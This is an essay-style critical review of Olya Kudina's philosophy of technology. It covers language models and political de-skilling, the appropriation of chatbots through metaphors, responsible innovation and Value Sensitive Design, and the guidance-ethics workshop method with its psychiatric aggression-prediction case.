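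In *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, Kudina and de Boer (2024) examine the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They think these models may weaken people's ability to engage critically and act together, which they call political de-skilling. This could happen even if a chatbot gave only true answers, so they see a deeper problem than misinformation, the usual focus of debates about language models and democracy.

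They draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt's distinction between speech and language, and on Foucault's work on "counter-conduct", his term for ways of resisting how one is governed. They suggest responding with *parrhesia*, the ancient Greek practice of speaking frankly despite the risk, which Foucault also studied. They argue that people who practise it can still form themselves as political subjects in relation to language models, so the loss of skill is not inevitable. This is a philosophical argument about what could happen. Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out how much skill they are losing.

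Kudina is more hopeful about education. In *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) argue that chatbots can help students with proleptic reasoning, which means anticipating and answering objections to an argument. A student can ask a chatbot for objections to an essay, decide which are good and revise the essay accordingly. The chatbot's mistakes are useful because the student has to think to spot them.

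The article also examines how people appropriate language models through metaphors. People who compare a chatbot to a calculator expect it to be reliable, but a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same sum, as a calculator does. The comparison with a car leaves responsibility with the driver, who had to learn to drive first. Ballsun-Stanton prefers to describe ChatGPT as a drunk tutor, who always sounds authoritative and is usually right. Each metaphor suggests a different way of using the same product, which illustrates what Kudina means by appropriation.

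The two papers are compatible, because Kudina and colleagues think language models are most valuable to people who already know the subject and understand the technology's limits. People who ask a chatbot about an election may have neither that background knowledge nor a teacher who expects them to argue with the chatbot. The evidence for the educational benefits is also modest. It includes reports from students in Ballsun-Stanton's own classes, who said that producing better work with AI took them more time.

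### A slow method for systems that keep changing

Kudina's book leaves open two questions that are especially important for AI. One is whether the lemniscate can describe how a society or political community, not just an individual, makes sense of a technology. The other is how it would account for self-teaching algorithms, which produce new forms of use as they learn from users' behaviour.

Self-teaching algorithms make the interview method harder to apply. All seven participants in the sex selection study were discussing the same chip. Two people discussing the assistant on their phones may have had quite different experiences, because the system has adapted to each of them or the company has updated it between the interviews. The voice assistant chapter is already dated, because it describes devices that required short commands, whereas people can talk to a chatbot based on a language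 model at length and change their minds halfway through. Children learning to give curt orders may now be less of a concern than children confiding in a machine that is always available.

However, habits such as asking a machine before asking a friend can outlast many versions of a product, and people can describe them in an interview. Kudina's method could follow such habits well if researchers returned to the same people every year or so and recorded which version of a system each person was using. This would be slow but would supply the comparison over time that the Glass study lacked.

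Scale is a harder problem because political de-skilling, if it exists, would be a small loss in each of a very large number of people, and a handful of interviews could not detect it or show how it was distributed. Kudina suggests that researchers could use computer simulations of many interacting agents to explore how values shift across a sociotechnical system. But the programmer would have to decide in advance how each agent revises its values, and interviews with a few people provide little basis for that decision. Large surveys repeated over several years would complement interviews better than simulations would, and researchers could use the interviews to work out which questions to ask.

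## Responsible innovation, design, and whether the approach can reject a technology

Responsible innovation is a family of research and policy approaches that predates Kudina's work. Its advocates want societal values to shape an innovation from the start, while it is still easy to change, and want the people it will affect to help choose those values. In *Values in responsible research and innovation*, Boenink and Kudina (2020) share both aims but think the field has skipped the basic questions of what a value is and how to find out which values are at stake.

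### Ready-made values

The two most cited approaches differ on this. René von Schomberg takes values from the European Union's treaties and its charter of rights. He argues that an innovation should be ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, and he spells this out with values such as safety, privacy and gender equality. Stakeholders then help to settle the trade-offs, such as how much loss of privacy is acceptable. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten list almost no values. They ask innovators to anticipate, include others, reflect and respond, and they let stakeholders say what matters.

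Boenink and Kudina argue that both approaches risk an "entity trap", in which people treat values as ready-made things to be found in a treaty or in a stakeholder's head. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they attribute this partly to grammar. "Privacy" and "autonomy" are nouns, so they sound like names of objects, but people arrive at them by valuing particular things in particular situations. Someone who forgets this will tend not to ask what a stakeholder means by privacy. They will also assume that a conflict between privacy and safety can be handled only by ranking one above the other or trading some of one for some of the other. People can also reinterpret the values, which sometimes removes the conflict.

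This criticism fits the users of the two frameworks better than their founders. Von Schomberg presents his values as European and accepts that they could change. Stilgoe and colleagues never claim that stakeholders can simply report their values, though they don't discuss the question either. But when Boenink and Kudina reviewed the articles published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* through 2018, they found that most authors took the existence of values for granted, although some were well aware of the difficulty.

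### Patient autonomy in practice

Boenink and Kudina propose starting from what people do. Someone who drives to work every day may have started because there was no bus, and doesn't decide each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. Neither a survey asking this person to rank the two values nor a treaty would capture that history.

Boenink and Kudina set researchers three tasks: to describe how a practice embodies a value, to explain why the practice took that form, and to trace its history. Their example of patient autonomy helps show how the tasks differ, though they develop it mainly for the first.

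Many countries legally require doctors to respect patients' autonomy, and most doctors intend to. The law doesn't specify how to do this when a Mr Smith comes in with a minor complaint for the third week in a row, or when an insurer's new information system has severely limited the available treatments. The descriptive task is to study such consultations and work out what doctors and patients treat as respect for autonomy, including things they wouldn't think to mention.

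The explanatory task is to ask which problem a routine was meant to solve and whether the routine still fits. Boenink and Kudina suggest looking for the "exemplary situation" behind a rule, and ask what kind of patient, family and doctor the Dutch euthanasia rules suit best. Similarly, consent rules work well for an alert patient who sees a doctor occasionally and faces one decision at a time. They work less well when doctors monitor the patient's body continuously and an algorithm predicts health problems, because the patient may receive a warning they never asked for.

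The historical task is to find out how the routine developed. Doctors used to make many decisions for their patients, and respect for autonomy grew partly as a reaction to that. A researcher who knows this history can ask how the value might change, for example whether autonomy will come to include a right not to know what the algorithm predicts. This takes imagination, which the history helps to constrain.

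Boenink and Kudina concede several limitations. When an emerging technology has no practice to study yet, researchers have to rely on existing practices, experimental settings such as clinical research, and the promises and fears already in circulation. Researchers also gain influence over stakeholders by interpreting what they do, so Boenink and Kudina want researchers to keep discussing those interpretations with them. The work is slow, and findings about a few settings are hard to turn into policy.

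They therefore offer their approach as a supplement to the other two. Their example of combining approaches is AI4People, a European initiative that published five principles for artificial intelligence in 2018. They consider it partly practice-based because its authors reinterpreted four principles of medical ethics for AI and added a fifth, explicability. This reading is generous, because those authors drew up the framework in consultation with twelve experts, and other stakeholders had little part in it.

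### Twelve values for designers

Engineers have their own version of the entity trap. In Value Sensitive Design, a method developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues, designers first work out who has a stake in a product and which values may conflict. They then study how those values apply where people will use the product, and build a system that supports those values. To help designers begin, the founders listed twelve values. Some, such as autonomy and trust, are traditional moral values, while others, such as calmness and ownership, are more typical of the computing community. The list also includes privacy and informed consent, and the founders later added courtesy. They call the list open to revision, but write that these values have a "distinctive claim" on a designer's resources.

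Kudina sides with the critics of the list. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues traced it to the culture of computing professionals and to American ideals of the 1960s. Alan Borning had worked on the method with Friedman. He and Michael Muller later argued that its advocates should say which culture the list came from and look for values among stakeholders.

Value Sensitive Design researchers mostly define privacy as control over information and protect it through informed consent, but the comments on Google Glass showed that people also mean other things by it. Kudina notes that some contact-tracing apps used in the pandemic protected privacy well, but their developers assumed that everyone owned a smartphone and could use it. She also cites research with citizens in which a heavy emphasis on privacy tended to crowd out solidarity.

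She would add a study of appropriation to the early stages of the method. Designers would find out how people make sense of the planned product before deciding what privacy requires of it. They would also examine what they themselves mean by "privacy".

The obvious difficulty is deciding who would do this. Kudina trusts designers to do the study themselves and doesn't want to place an ethicist on their team, though she says they would need extra training and time. Later in the same chapter, she mentions a "potential need to involve a philosopher in some way". Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had already concluded that trained ethicists suit such work better than engineers. They have a point, because Kudina's interview method is slow and a team with a deadline would be tempted to cut it down to ordinary user research. Even a thorough study would leave the team with choices, because one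 product can't serve every meaning of privacy equally well. Kudina expects these trade-offs to be better informed, but she doesn't offer a rule for making them.

### Guidance ethics and the psychiatric ward

Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek proposed an "ethical constructive technology assessment" in *Beyond checklists*. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society, usually to inform decisions about it. Constructive assessment does this while the technology is still in development. The three objected to ethical checklists because assessors who use them look only for harm, hold their principles fixed and overlook differences between users.

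Their main example is telecare, in which nurses treat patients at a distance. Nurses who could not see their patients were less able to judge them by age or ethnicity, a benefit that a list of adverse effects would not include. Some physicians refused the equipment because they objected to handing part of their responsibility to a telecare centre, although they had no complaint about how the equipment worked.

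Verbeek and Tijink (2019), in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, turned this kind of accompaniment into a workshop method that they call guidance ethics. Daniël Tijink works for ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society. ECP assembled a working group that included Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, several ministries, the national police, care providers and university ethicists. A workshop has three phases:

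1. **Case.** Participants describe a particular technology in a particular place, such as a feeding robot in a home for disabled people, in words that an outsider can follow.
2. **Dialogue.** They list the people it affects, including those who don't use it. They collect good and bad effects, at first without judging how likely or desirable these are, and identify the values involved.
3. **Options for action.** They look for changes to the technology, to its surroundings and to the way people use it.

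Verbeek and Tijink recommend ten to thirty participants, with at most fifteen in one conversation, and preferably people with the power to act on the results.

One of their cases concerns software that the university hospital in Utrecht had tested but not yet introduced. It analysed anonymised clinical notes to estimate the chance that a psychiatric patient would become aggressive within a period such as thirty days. Aggression was common, with hundreds of reports a year. The software predicted it slightly better than the questionnaires staff filled in to assess the risk, and considerably better than the staff's own impressions. After a warning, staff and patient could choose a response together, such as medication, more exercise or having a relative stay the night.

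One fear was that psychiatrists would trust the software blindly, so one proposed change to the technology was to hide its estimate until the psychiatrist had entered their own. Options for changing the surroundings included a "red button" that patients or relatives could use to have an estimate set aside if they were convinced it was wrong, and agreements about when to use the software, possibly including not using it at all. To change how the software was used, staff would learn to explain it as they explain an MRI scan, and patients would know that they could ask for a second opinion.

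These proposals are useful because a general principle such as human oversight would not have led anyone to hide the estimate until the psychiatrist had made a judgement. However, Verbeek and Tijink don't report which options the hospital adopted or what happened to patients afterwards, so the case shows that the method produces ideas but not whether they work.

The example of Facebook's news feed gives more reason for concern. Facebook's representative in the working group contributed it, though Verbeek and Tijink take responsibility for the text. They explain that the feed ranks posts partly by engagement, and that giving people what they want can push sensational stories up. The options they list include removing fake accounts, ranking fake news lower, working with fact-checkers and teaching media literacy, but not ending the use of engagement to rank posts.

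### Asking "how" instead of "whether"

That omission may come from the question participants start with. In the slides *Waardengedreven Dialogen Digitalisering*, which extend the method to generative AI, Tijink (2023) contrasts the classical question "Is it allowed?" with "How can it be better?" According to the contents of Tijink's (2022) workshop manual, *Handleiding*, preparation includes an opening conversation with the initiator. People who meet at an initiator's request to improve a technology are unlikely to reject it altogether.

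Verbeek and Tijink anticipate this objection. They reply that "not" is still an answer to the question of how, and that if a technology proves incompatible with people's values, the method's outcome is that they had better not use it. They think that starting with "yes or no" ends the conversation before anyone has looked for conditions under which the technology would be acceptable. This is a reasonable defence of asking "how" before "yes or no". But they also think ethics can rarely stop a technology, and none of their four published cases ends in a refusal. The closest is the possibility of not using the software for a particular patient.

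In *Guidance Ethics as Enabling Infrastructure*, Verbeek assigns the setting of limits to "negative ethics", which uses norms and principles to protect people from harm. He distinguishes this from "positive ethics", which promotes values, and presents guidance ethics as a further kind that is positive, works from the bottom up and starts from inside. On this division, rejecting a technology outright would normally fall to negative ethics, which uses the kind of standard that ethics from within was supposed to avoid relying on.

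### From what people value to what they should do

A deeper problem is that a description of people's values doesn't establish what anyone should do. Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this objection to Value Sensitive Design, warning that designers who study stakeholders' values may slide from "is" to "ought". Kudina reports the warning in her discussion of that method, but it applies at least as much to her own. Suppose that in twenty years people no longer minded strangers filming them in a changing room. Researchers studying appropriation would record a new meaning of privacy, but calling the change a loss would require a reason that their study could not supply.

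Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, describe the same gap in technology assessment. Discussions with stakeholders tend to shift from whether a technology is acceptable to whether people will accept it. Assessors often set aside the question of acceptability as subjective because they want to appear neutral.

Boenink and Kudina answer the is-ought objection by limiting their claim. They divide moral work into identifying values, deliberating about them and deciding, and say they are concerned only with identifying. The objection does not apply to a method that stops there, but somebody else then has to supply the standard for deliberating and deciding.

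Verbeek has been more willing to supply a standard for evaluation. In a FutureLearn course that draws on his *Moralizing Technology*, designers evaluate the influence they expect a technology to have by asking whether it agrees with particular norms or principles, whether it will have desirable results, and whether it fits a view of the good life. Because this evaluation is a separate step, Verbeek can answer the charge that he derives values from facts. But these are familiar questions from moral philosophy, and using them makes his ethics look less different from the kind he set out to replace.

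### A weak and a strong reading

Kudina had helped state this problem before she and Verbeek published their article on Google Glass. In *Can the technological mediation approach improve technology assessment?*, De Boer, Hoek and Kudina (2018) examined the proposal for an ethical constructive technology assessment and found two ways to read it.

On the weak reading, mediation theory adds to existing technology assessment. De Haan's master's thesis at Twente, for example, analyses public discussions among people who were considering sex selection, and concludes that the analysis yielded valuable extra material for assessing the technology. An assessment office could add such material to its reports and keep its usual criteria without believing that technologies help to constitute people and their values. De Boer and his co-authors therefore consider this reading uncommitted to mediation theory.

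On the strong reading, assessors have to take that belief seriously. In *Can the Technological Mediation Approach Improve TA Practice?* (2019), a summary of a talk on the same argument, Kudina and de Boer say that mediation theorists object to the "external yardstick procedure" in technology assessment. If values take shape within people's relations with technology, an assessor has no outside standard to judge by. The task is then to work out how to live with technologies that are also changing the person who asks. De Boer and his co-authors think this gives ethics a wholly new scope but is incompatible with existing forms of assessment. A parliament deciding whether to license a device, for example, needs criteria it can apply.

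Kudina's later work doesn't settle whether the weak or the strong reading is right. Her proposals to supplement Value Sensitive Design and responsible innovation fit the weak reading, since designers and policymakers keep their own procedures. But she also writes that her analysis does not judge by external criteria, which fits the strong reading.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, for two reasons. First, existing assessment has no neutral standard either. Lucivero and colleagues point out that assessors already favour certain values, for example by assuming that a more inclusive process leads to better results. Second, mediation theorists can help make such assumptions explicit, as Lucivero and colleagues recommend.

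The other reason is that a standard can be useful as long as it is sufficiently independent of the technology that people are judging, even if other technologies have influenced it. The idea that patients may contest decisions about their treatment developed alongside many medical devices, but software that predicts aggression played no part in shaping it. A hospital could reject the software on that ground without claiming that its standards are free of all technological influence. Most of the people Kudina interviewed about the sex selection chip similarly rejected it because they thought parents should accept the child they get. So an ethicist can refuse a technology from within by appealing to commitments that people already have and still hold after considering the new case.

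This kind of refusal is weakest where people have grown used to something harmful, or where those who suffer from it have no say. Boenink and Kudina seem to recognise this in their advice on choosing an approach. They say a list of substantive values may be crucial for identifying minimum requirements when an innovation is meant to correct a situation that most people consider wrong. Their own approach has more to offer when a practice is largely acceptable and the question is how to improve it. This division is sensible, but it means the firmest refusals will come from the treaties and principles they criticised.

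Boenink and Kudina leave open whether those minimum requirements hold for everyone. They call themselves "agnostic" about whether a practice-based approach can avoid moral relativism, the view that no moral standard is valid beyond the people who hold it. But they think people can judge what is better or worse by comparing practices, studying their history and building a shared viewpoint that includes as many of those involved as possible. Inclusion is itself a value, however, and some communities have managed for a long time without it. An ethicist working from within could show such a community that excluding people defeats its own aims. If exclusion didn't defeat those aims, the ethicist would need another reason to call it wrong.
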